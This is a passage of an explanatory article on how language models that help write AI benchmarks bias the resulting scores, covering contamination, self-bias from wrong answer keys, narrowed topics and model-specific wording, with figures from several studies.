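# Language models in the writing of AI benchmarks: how they bias scores, and the rules that limit their use

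## How a benchmark item is made, and where a language model can enter

A benchmark is a standard test for measuring and comparing AI systems. Benchmarks for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often look like school exams, with a set of questions, an answer key, and a rule for scoring responses. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets with one or more metrics and a way to combine the results. The score should reflect something broader than performance on the test itself, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls the phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the key.

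Language models now write parts of many of these tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 43.3 percent had new items written by hand, 31.2 percent had data generated by language models, and many had both. Some later projects use models much more extensively. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, relied on Claude Opus 4.8 in all four stages of its construction. *EvalBuilder* (2026) gives a model 960 minutes to build an entire benchmark of about 50 tasks, including the program that scores the responses.

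A test that a language model helped write may be easier for language models in general, or for that one model, even if no question has ever leaked. This section follows a single question from idea to finished test to show how that could happen.

### One quiz question, from topic to filter

A benchmark is made up of items, each a single question or task with everything needed to score it. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of models as benchmark writers, treats an item as a question, a reference answer and some metadata. A fair amount of work comes before an item reaches that finished form.

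Suppose someone is writing a quiz on the history of engineering. They first need a seed topic, the subject an item is based on, and choose the Eddystone Rocks, a reef off Plymouth in England where engineers built four lighthouses one after another. A language model could have supplied this topic. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes BenchMaker, a system that automates the whole process. A model generates attributes, each with a range of possible values, and BenchMaker picks some at random as the brief for each new question.

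Next the author looks up the fact that John Smeaton designed the tower that entered service in 1759. The fact might come from a printed history, Wikipedia, a search engine or a chatbot. Some projects spend most of their budget on gathering material. *DRBench Pro* lists $1,611 in model fees for its 144 cases, of which $1,293 went on building graphs of information around 48 starting subjects.

The next step is to write the question text. "Who designed the third Eddystone lighthouse?" is ambiguous because Henry Winstanley reconstructed the first lighthouse, which he had built, after a single winter. Anyone who counts the reconstruction separately gets a different answer. A safer wording is "Who designed the Eddystone lighthouse that entered service in 1759?"

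Models also write invalid questions at this stage. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović had OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two reading tests, CondaQA (about negation) and DROP (about quantities). Prompts based on the instructions for human crowdworkers produced few valid questions. The researchers rewrote the prompts over several rounds, had the model write eight questions for each passage, and kept the first that passed a series of automatic checks. Even then, one of the researchers judged only 72.8 percent of a CondaQA sample valid, and 88.7 percent of a DROP sample.

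A multiple-choice quiz also needs distractors, the wrong options. Henry Winstanley, John Rudyerd and James Douglass are good ones here because each designed one of the other Eddystone towers. Someone who vaguely associates all four names with the reef still has to know which man built which tower. A model asked for three wrong answers might return these names, or it might return three famous engineers with no connection to lighthouses, which would make the question much easier.

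The author scores responses against a reference answer, in this case "John Smeaton". For an essay question, the reference answer could be a full worked solution or a list of points to look for. BenchMaker has a model write an explanation, the options and a label marking the correct one, and then answer the question several times. If the most common response conflicts with the label, the model compares the two lines of reasoning and picks one. The researchers checked 80 finished questions by hand and found three with a wrong label and three with no correct option, an error rate of 7.5 percent.

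Metadata is the information attached to an item. The lighthouse question might carry the labels "history of engineering", "single choice" and "medium difficulty". *ZenGen* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding, records each item's tested capability, source, difficulty and verification status, among other things. Models can fill in such labels quickly, though not always well. In the BenchMaker experiments, the difficulty that the researchers requested from GPT-4o mini had almost no relation to how hard the questions were for other models (a rank correlation of 0.021, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

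Last, the author filters out questions that are ambiguous, have a wrong answer key, or are too easy to be informative. Zheng and colleagues passed 16,669 model-written items through automatic checks, a panel of at least ten models, and another model that judged quality, and kept 14,893. This kind of filter catches real errors, but it could also remove a sound question because most of the models on the panel got it wrong. A model can therefore influence a test even when people wrote every word of it.

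### Why authors use models anyway

People who can write hard questions are scarce and expensive. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), a study of the economics of language models, reports that experts earned about $100 an hour to write and check questions for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems. More than 50 finance professionals helped write the questions in *FinFIRST* (2026), a test of financial research. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) drew on 49 experts from 12 industries, who averaged about ten years of experience, and outside vendors had to find and vet them.

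By comparison, BenchMaker produces a question for about half a cent in 0.38 minutes. *FinInteract* (2026), a test of how models handle ambiguous questions about company filings, reports a cost of $0.31 per accepted item, or about $54 for all 173. These figures somewhat understate the full cost because they cover only model fees. *FinInteract* leaves out the labor of the people who spot-checked its items. Gill and colleagues paid $1,744 for human answers to their generated questions to find out which ones were unambiguous. Still, writing items with a model is clearly cheaper.

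Writing a test with a language model is also faster, which matters because a new test can be out of date within months. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, add that a human-written test may not be feasible for some languages and subjects.

Across 12 models, scores on BenchMaker's questions had a correlation of 0.967 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a respected human-annotated benchmark covering many academic subjects. Someone who wanted only a rough ranking of those 12 models would have lost little by using BenchMaker's cheap test.

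### Two problems called contamination

Researchers use the word "contamination" for two different things. The usual meaning is exposure: the tested model saw the test, or a close copy of it, during training. Some researchers also count reworded or translated questions, according to *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025). Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, divide exposure into three types:

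- Guideline contamination: the model saw the instructions for writing or labeling the items, often with worked examples.
- Raw-text contamination: the model saw the text behind the items, such as an encyclopedia article on the Eddystone lighthouses, without the questions.
- Annotation contamination: the model saw the labels, and if these belong to the test portion, the result is worthless.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the countermeasure that each defeats. Keeping the test set private stops only the type in which the item itself reached the training data. It does not help, for instance, when the source documents were already public or when a model finds the answers online during the test.

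Generator bias is a different problem, in which a test suits models because a model shaped it. If the author had a model write the whole lighthouse quiz offline this morning and gave the quiz to the same model this afternoon, the questions could not have been in its training data, but the model might still have an advantage. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the group behind BenchMaker, traces this advantage to three sources. The model that writes the questions tends to choose subjects on which it performs well. It also phrases questions in a style that it handles easily. And when it puts a wrong answer in the key, it is likely to give the same wrong answer as a test-taker and get the mark. For example, if it wrongly put "John Rudyerd" in the key, it would probably score the point by repeating that answer, while a careful human historian would lose the point for answering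 correctly.

The standard precautions against exposure (secrecy, fresh questions, searching the training data for copies) do not address this, which is reason enough to distinguish the two. The literature does not always do so. *Preference Leakage* (2025), for example, uses "contamination" for a case where the grader is related to the model that generated the graded model's training data.

Generator bias and exposure can also occur together, as when an author pastes draft questions into a commercial chatbot. The reply may introduce generator bias, and the upload may expose the questions if the company later trains on user input. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of risks from general-purpose AI, lists this kind of exposure as post-deployment contamination. It also counts the prompts used to generate synthetic data among the guidelines that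 can leak.

### Higher scores for every model, or for one

Generator bias can raise scores in two ways. Under general inflation, every model scores higher than it would on a comparable human-written test. This distorts absolute scores but does not change the ranking if all models gain equally. Under relative inflation, only the generator gains (self-bias), or the generator and other models from the same developer (family bias), which distorts the ranking.

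The experiment by Gill and colleagues shows the general kind well because they could compare each model-written test with its human-written original. CondaQA scores are the percentage of correct answers, while DROP scores measure how much the response's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Tested model | DROP, human-written | DROP, written by GPT-4-Turbo | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, written by GPT-4-Turbo |
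|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

On DROP, all five models gained between 16 and 25 points and their order did not change. This is close to pure general inflation. (The researchers kept only generated questions that one of them judged valid and on which at least two of three annotators agreed, and this cleaning may explain part of the gap.)

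The CondaQA results are less clear. GPT-4o went from last place to first, while Llama-3.3-70B, which had been first, gained almost nothing. On the strictest measure, which requires correct answers to the same question about four versions of a passage, Llama did worse on the generated test. Self-bias doesn't seem to explain the new order, because GPT-4-Turbo wrote the questions and fell from second place to fourth. Two other OpenAI models gained the most, which could be family bias or chance in a fairly small sample. The results do show that scores can be inflated unevenly, so a test that is easier for nearly every model can still change the ranking.

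Xu and colleagues found a clear case of relative inflation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write and score a translation test, and each model ranked itself first when results were averaged over four languages. Family bias seems to be weaker. Zheng and colleagues found it measurable but typically modest, and it did not always favor the developer's own models. Some authors try to reduce both self-bias and family bias by dividing the work among several models. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) used four models to write its questions so that no single model's habits would dominate. But all four came from OpenAI or Google, so I expect the mixture to reduce family bias less than self-bias.

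The BenchMaker paper contains an argument that errors in a test do little harm to rankings, and it shows quite precisely where relative inflation comes in. Suppose that a fraction K of the items is faulty, and that models A and B are equally likely to get the mark on a faulty item. The faulty items then add the same amount to both scores. They shrink the gap between A and B by a factor of 1 − K, but they do not reverse it. Yuan and colleagues attach a condition, which is that the errors favor neither model. If A wrote the answer key, that condition probably fails, and the gap becomes:

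observed gap = (1 − K) × true gap + K × (A's score on faulty items − B's score on faulty items)

Take the 7.5 percent error rate from the hand check, and say that B is really 3 points better. If A gets the mark on 80 percent of the faulty items because it repeats its own mistakes, and B on only 20 percent, the observed gap is 0.925 × (−3) + 0.075 × 60, or about +1.7. The weaker model now leads. (The 80 and 20 are invented.)

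### Decisions that rest on scores

How much an inflated score matters depends on how people use it. A hospital choosing between two AI assistants can tolerate general inflation if it is even, because the better assistant still scores higher. Relative inflation could lead the hospital to buy the wrong one. Sainz and colleagues make the same point about exposure, which inflates the contaminated model's score and causes people to prefer it over others. Angulo and colleagues note that claims about model performance already inform decisions about patients, defendants and job or loan applicants, and Bean and colleagues warn of policies that rest on weak tests.

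Either kind of inflation can, however, push a model over a fixed pass mark, and many safety decisions depend on one. Suppose a developer will release a medical assistant only if it catches 90 percent of dangerous drug combinations, and the assistant scores 84 percent on questions that pharmacists wrote but 91 percent on questions that a model wrote. If the developer relies on the model-written questions, it will release a product that should have failed. In a test for dangerous abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, an easy test by contrast makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the likely result is unnecessary caution. If a developer uses its own model to write its safety tests, self-bias could also make that model look safer than a competitor's.

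## Measuring how much a test favours the model that wrote it

A model may score well on a test it wrote because the test favours it, or because the model is good and the test is easy. To tell these apart, researchers need to estimate how the model would have scored if something else had written the questions. In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the model with other models, and its own test with a human-written one.

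### Turning self-bias into a number

The measure starts from relative performance, which is a model's score divided by the mean score of a group of reference models on the same test. Self-bias is the difference between two such ratios:

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

Suppose a model scores 80 on a test it wrote, and the reference models average 64. Its relative performance is 80/64, or 1.25. On a human-written test of the same subject, it scores 60 and the reference models average 50, which gives 1.20. The self-bias is the difference between the two ratios, 0.05. The model's raw score is 20 points higher on its own test, but the reference models' average is also 14 points higher, so most of the rise is general inflation. Dividing by the reference models' average removes most of that inflation.

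Multiplying self-bias by the reference mean converts it back into points. At a mean of 60, a self-bias of 0.05 equals 3 points.

Ratios move toward 1 as a test gets easier, which can distort the self-bias measure. If the same model, with its ratio of 1.20 on the human-written test, writes a test so easy that the reference models average 90, even a perfect 100 gives a ratio of only 1.11. Its self-bias would then be −0.09 at best, however much the test favoured it. For weak models, the distortion raises self-bias instead. A model that scores 40 against a mean of 50 on the human-written test (0.80) and 80 against a mean of 90 on an easy one (0.89) shows a self-bias of 0.09, although it is still 10 points behind. The measure is most reliable when the two tests are about equally hard.

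### Seven models take their own tests

Yuan and colleagues had seven models write tests with BenchMaker, their automated system, and then gave every test to all seven. For comparison, they used two human-written tests, MATH (mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (language understanding). The last column below shows which of these two were probably in each model's training data, according to the researchers' statistical check.

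| Model | Self-bias, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Human-written tests probably seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 | neither |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 | neither |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 | neither |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021 | 0.006 | both |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013 | MMLU-Pro |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008 | −0.006 | both |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027 | MMLU-Pro |
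| Average | 0.103 | 0.058 | |

Twelve of the 14 values are positive. At a reference mean of 60, the averages would equal about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding, enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

However, the mathematics average is high largely because of one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which accounts for more than half of the total. The other six average 0.056, so the advantage for a typical model in this group was probably closer to 0.06 than to 0.10.

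The effect also appears with AttrPrompt, a simpler generation method than BenchMaker. A later round of experiments used many random draws from a pool of 16 reference models. The average self-bias with BenchMaker was 0.121 in mathematics, 0.080 in language understanding and 0.110 in commonsense reasoning. With AttrPrompt, it was 0.143, 0.115 and 0.109.

### Swapping one ingredient at a time

Yuan and colleagues changed parts of the test separately to find out how much wrong labels, choice of subject and style of wording each contribute to self-bias. To measure the effect of wrong labels, for example, they kept the human-written questions but replaced the official answers with the model's own, and graded all the models against those answers.

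| Source of bias | Who chose the questions | Who worded them | Who supplied the answers | Effect in mathematics | Effect in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | people | people | the model | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | the model | o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | people | the model | people | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

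Wrong labels have by far the largest effect in both subjects. The percentages are shares of the three effects added together, and that sum is larger than the measured self-bias. It is 0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding. The three effects must therefore overlap or partly cancel when they occur together. Wrong labels alone reproduce 89 percent of the measured self-bias in mathematics and 95 percent in language understanding.

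One likely reason for the mismatch is that the wrong-label experiment used human-written questions. A model that picks its own questions may stay with subjects it knows and so make fewer mistakes in the answer key. This would help the model but also reduce the benefit it gets from wrong labels.

The question-domain estimate is the least reliable of the three. It required people to reword and answer the model's questions, which was impractical at this scale, so OpenAI's o3-mini did both. If o3-mini makes the same mistakes as some of the tested models, its answer key also favours those models. This is a particular concern for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI also developed.

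The number of errors in an answer key is also a poor guide to how much the model that wrote it gains, because an error helps that model only if it repeats the error and the other models do not. When o3-mini was used to check the labels, Qwen-Plus had the most wrong of the seven models (18.1 percent), but its self-bias in mathematics was only 0.058, compared with 0.14 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had 10 percent wrong.

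A further experiment gives weaker support for the breakdown. Having other models help recheck the answers cut self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, while having them reword the questions cut it to 0.107. But the rechecking raised label accuracy only from 87.7 to 89.2 percent, so most of the errors remained. The evidence that wrong labels matter most is fairly good, but the exact shares could easily be wrong.

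### The human-written test is not neutral

Self-bias is only as reliable as the human-written test in the formula. If a model saw that test during training, its score there is too high, and its self-bias looks too small. The inflated score also raises the reference mean, so models that had not seen the test look worse on it by comparison, and their self-bias looks too large.

The results fit this pattern closely. In language understanding, the three models that had probably not seen MMLU-Pro have self-biases of 0.11 to 0.13, while the four that had probably seen it are all below 0.03. In mathematics, the two models that had probably seen MATH have the lowest self-biases. GPT-4o's 0.013 in language understanding may therefore be an underestimate, and GPT-4o mini's 0.12 an overestimate.

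The check for exposure is not independent evidence, however. It uses a model's results on synthetic tests to predict its score on the human-written test, and flags the model if it scores much higher than predicted. A flagged model will tend to have a low self-bias whatever the reason for the gap. DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B specialize in long reasoning, so they might look worse on model-written mathematics only because the tests were easier and left them less room to outscore other models.

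The averages are more reliable than the individual values because the relative performances of the reference models always average exactly 1 on any test. If the seven generators were also the only reference models, as the description of this experiment suggests, their relative performances on the human-written test average 1 regardless of any earlier exposure to it. The average self-bias is then their average relative performance on their own tests, minus 1. Exposure shifts self-bias from one model to another without changing the average. With the larger pool of 16 reference models, the effects of exposure on the average cancel only partially.

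Even a human-written test that no model has seen can suit some models better than others. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares scores on full benchmarks with scores on a selected set of anchor questions from each. Switching to the anchor questions raised the average score of Google's Gemma models by 2.04 points on MMLU but lowered it by 0.51 on HellaSwag, a commonsense test. Meta's Llama models lost 1.48 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.14 on WinoGrande, another commonsense test. Each comparison used the same models on both benchmarks, so a change in the mix of models cannot explain the difference. A 2-point shift is about a third of the average self-bias in mathematics at a reference mean of 60, so the choice of human-written test could noticeably change a model's measured self-bias.

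### Results from newer models

All seven models in the *Silencer* experiment are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on school-level and competition mathematics, so the wrong-label effect should be smaller there, though it could return on questions near the limit of their ability.

Xu and colleagues found generator bias in open-ended chat as well as translation, and *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani and Ramineni, 2025) reports it in test collections for search systems. Several projects from 2026 make a cleaner comparison by keeping the source material fixed and changing only the model that writes the test. This avoids the problems with a human-written baseline, but it can show only whether a model does better on its own test than on another model's.

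The clearest recent case is in *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that grade conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations, one with a deliberate flaw, and the tested model has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the published version and ranked second of 21 models on it. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.979). The second version had only 107 usable pairs, against 652 in the first, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but each of the two models ranked higher on the version it wrote, as self-bias predicts.

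Wrong labels are a less obvious explanation here, because the instructions fix the flaw's position and type before the generator writes the conversation, and another model then checks that the flaw is there. A model may more easily detect flaws written in its own style. If so, the large share that *Silencer* attributes to wrong labels may not apply to other kinds of test.

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026) tests open-ended text generation in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and scores responses against reference answers from several models. Including a model's own reference answers raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models. A separate experiment replaced one model family's references with those of an outside family. This lowered the score of the model that wrote the original references by about 0.03 to 0.05, while replacing an unrelated family's references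 changed its score by less than 0.01. Other models from the same family as the original writer also scored lower, most clearly in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, which is direct evidence of family bias.

Other projects found little or nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialKnowEval*, used Qwen-Plus to write a large test of industrial knowledge and then had Claude Opus 5.5 write 300 new questions from 100 of the same source texts. Two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on the Qwen-written questions than on the Claude-written ones, while ten other models scored 0.5 points higher. The difference of −2.6 points has a 95 percent confidence interval from −6.4 to +1.1, so a large advantage for the Qwen models is unlikely. (The version of Qwen-Plus that took the test was slightly newer than the one that wrote it.)

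*DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark with items written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, reports a similar result. In a regression that controlled for each model's ability, the generator and the type of task, models from the generator's family had only a small and statistically insignificant advantage. Model rankings on the three sets of items also had correlations of at least 0.91.

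Some of the other reassuring results are weaker than they look:

- *EpiQAL* (2026), a test of epidemiology, has new questions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a check on those from a Qwen model. With both families left out, the rankings on its three parts had correlations of 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00. This shows that the choice of generator matters little for the other models, but not whether either generator favors itself.
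- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports almost no family advantage for four generator families, and none of them came first on its own test. But a model can gain from self-bias without coming first. The index also compares the generator's family with all other models on the same test, so a weak family could have a real advantage and still get a value near zero.

Individual models can have large gaps between their scores on their own family's tasks and on other tasks, even when the average gap is near zero. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) divided the writing of tasks for AI agents among several model families. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family. But GLM-5.1 solved 71.9 percent of its own family's tasks and 46.4 percent of the rest, and GPT-5.4-mini had a gap of 28.2 points. Removing each model's own-family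 tasks moved GLM-5.1 from second place to third but left the ranking otherwise almost unchanged.

Raw gaps like these could partly reflect easier tasks. If every model did well on the GLM tasks, GLM-5.1 would show a large gap even without favouritism. The family measure in the study by Zheng and colleagues has the same weakness, because it subtracts a model's average score on other families' tests from its average on its own family's tests. Dividing by a reference mean, as in *Silencer*, would help to separate favouritism from differences in difficulty.

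Much of this mixed evidence fits the idea that answer keys matter most, though *RankJudge* is the main exception. *IndustrialKnowEval* required the generator to take its answers from a supplied text, and *DynamicMCPBench* took its required results from recorded runs in which an agent had completed the task. Both methods make a generator less likely to put its own mistakes in the key. *Khmer PFGen-Bench*, by contrast, used the models' own writing as the standard, and the advantage was clear.

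Small samples are another reason to be careful with negative results. For Qwen-Plus alone, the 300-question comparison gave a difference of −1.3 points, with a confidence interval from −8.0 to +5.7. A check that small could easily miss an advantage of 3 to 6 points, the size that the *Silencer* averages suggest.

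## Topics and questions chosen by a model

Wrong answer keys caused most of the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues measured, while choice of subject and style of wording had smaller effects. But some tests have no answer key. A translation test can consist only of texts to translate, and a model that writes those texts determines their topics and style. The choice of topics also affects what a score means. If a quiz on the history of engineering has a perfect key but asks mostly about famous bridges, a high score is poor evidence of knowledge about canals, mines or lighthouses.

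### How the list of topics narrows

Suppose the author of the engineering quiz asks a model for 200 seed topics. A language model generates text by predicting likely continuations, so without more guidance it tends to propose subjects that are common in its training data. The list will probably include the Eiffel Tower and the Brooklyn Bridge but not the drainage of the English Fens. Models also favor some odd subjects. Lighthouses appear in half of the 20,000 stories generated for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), a study that traces such habits to the training data. If a model suggests the Eddystone Rocks to one author, it may suggest them to others too.

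Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, measured this narrowing in research proposals. They gave AI agents a library of papers published up to 2025, had them propose new research, and compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026. For one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and one field, automated research, they counted how many different tasks and methods appeared in equal numbers of proposals and papers.

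| Source of the ideas | Different tasks | Different methods | Different task–method pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Model, free choice | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Model, shown the field's most common tasks and methods | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Model, with an assigned topic | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Model, with an assigned topic and access to earlier proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

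When the model chose its own topics, it used fewer than a fifth as many tasks as the human researchers. Showing it which directions were already crowded made almost no difference, but assigning it a topic more than tripled the number of tasks. This suggests that much of the narrowing happens when the model picks the topic, and that an author can undo much of it by supplying the topics.

A long list of topics can still have gaps. In the last row, the model used more task–method pairs than the human researchers did, but its pairs covered only about half of the researchers' work, with common pairs weighted more heavily.

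Asking for more questions is a weak remedy because the model starts to repeat itself. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote 200 batches of five exam questions, each in a separate request with no record of the earlier batches. The first 30 batches were varied, but by batch 50 the model was reusing the same question structures with small changes. In the last 50 batches, 34 percent of the questions were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. The paper's solution includes giving the model a memory of what it has already written.

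Quality checks can narrow the test further by removing problems the model cannot solve. *InfoSynth* (Garg, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to generate Python programming problems, each with a solution and a set of tests. The model could revise the solution and tests several times, but if the solution still failed, the problem was left out of the benchmark. Hand inspection found 96 to 98 percent of the finished problems sound. But the finished sets were less novel than the first drafts, which the researchers attribute to more novel problems being harder for the model to solve.

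When the researchers asked only for harder variations, only about 220 of 1,007 problems remained, compared with about 540 of 1,002 in an ordinary set. (The paper's table describes these as the numbers removed, but its pass rates fit only if they are the numbers kept.) Some of the missing problems were near-duplicates, so GPT-4o's failures do not explain the whole loss, but any problem it could not solve was excluded from the test.

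Common topics can be easier for a model, depending on the model and the scoring. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares what models can state about obscure, moderately known and popular entities, measuring popularity by the number of entries in the Wikidata database. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2 improved in both recall (the share of known facts it produced, from 0.354 to 0.472) and precision (the share of its statements that were right, from 0.374 to 0.480). GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.472, but its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.622. A quiz about famous subjects would probably raise DeepSeek V3.2's score, while GPT-5.4's might rise or fall depending on how heavily the scoring penalized false statements.

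### Why switching models restores only part of the variety

Different models tend to produce similar questions and topics, so combining several models broadens a test less than an author might expect.

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified the earlier work behind each of 11,683 published papers and asked nine models to propose a new idea from it. Connecting separate lines of research was the main motivation for 12.1 percent of the human ideas and for 47.1 to 64.2 percent of the models' ideas, depending on the model. The researchers also compared the ideas of two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. On a scale with a maximum of 1, the two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83 to each other. Their similarity to the human idea was 0.72 for Qwen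 and 0.78 for DeepSeek.

Extra reasoning increased the concentration. Qwen3-8B proposed connecting separate lines of research 71.1 percent of the time with its thinking mode on, compared with 49.7 percent with it off. The comparison with people is not quite even because the human ideas had all passed peer review and the models' ideas had not. Reviewers may reject many proposals that only combine existing work.

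The best-known evidence that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Average similarity between the answers of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers warn that using a group of models may therefore not provide real diversity.

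Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures are less striking than they look. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will be fairly similar even when they express different ideas. In the original study's data, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers to the same request still passed 0.8 two to three times as often as those pairs, so some excess similarity remained, but the original study had no human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses used a river, which is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

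In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared how similar models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. They gave 23 models with downloadable weights 390 requests in 13 languages, each of which about three people had already answered in writing. Average similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models, and 0.657 between answers from different people. Using different models thus closed a little over half of the gap in similarity between one model and a group of people.

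That fraction is only a rough guide. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. The researchers found that length did not explain the repetition within one model, but they did not run the same check across models. The prompts were also ordinary chatbot requests, not instructions to write a test. But in *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) used standard creativity tests and also found that models resemble one another more than people do, even after controlling for the structure of the responses, so the claim is fairly well supported.

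If all the models used to write a benchmark favor the same familiar subjects, combining their output leaves those subjects overrepresented, which probably inflates scores in general. Combining output helps more against habits particular to one model, which are a source of self-bias.

Another option is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent of the classifiable responses to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Using a more varied generator is also possible, but *YourBench* (2025), which describes a system for generating tests from documents, found a trade-off between the variety of a model's questions and the share that were valid.

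### Wording that suits its writer

Even on an assigned topic, a model words questions differently than people would. Rahmani and Ramineni, for example, found that model-written search queries are longer than real ones. People often type a few keywords, so a search system that needs a full description of what the user wants could do better on the test than in practice.

A test's wording can also favor one model. Xu and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, describe two ways this could happen in translation. A model may translate more accurately when the source text resembles its own writing. If the model also grades the translations, it may recognize its own style and give it higher marks. Their study is the most detailed examination of bias from model-written questions, and it separates the effect of writing the test from that of grading it.

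Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language direction, following instructions that varied the topic, length and style. All three models then translated every text. The main results cover translation into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, languages in which the models are relatively weak.

For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations and then averaged the ranks, with 1 as the best. They defined self-bias as follows:

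bias = a model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other two models' tests

A negative value means the model ranks better on its own test. When each model both wrote and graded its test, the average ranks were as follows.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
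| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Each model came first on its own test. Someone who relied on Claude's test would therefore have chosen Claude, which came last on the other two. Claude's bias is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550, a little over half a place in a ranking of three.

To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers replaced the model's grades with those of MetricX-QE, a separate program that scores translations without a reference translation. They also measured the effect of grading alone, using source texts written by people.

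| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Wrote the texts and graded the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Writing the texts gave each model an advantage of roughly a tenth to a quarter of a place. When the models also did the grading, the bias doubled for Gemini, rose by about a quarter for GPT-4.1, and grew almost sixfold for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound, but the evidence is clear only for Claude. For Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading alone produced more bias than writing and grading together, the opposite of what one would expect if the two compounded. The researchers caution that the grading-only figures are not directly comparable because the texts were different.

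### Where the translation advantage comes from

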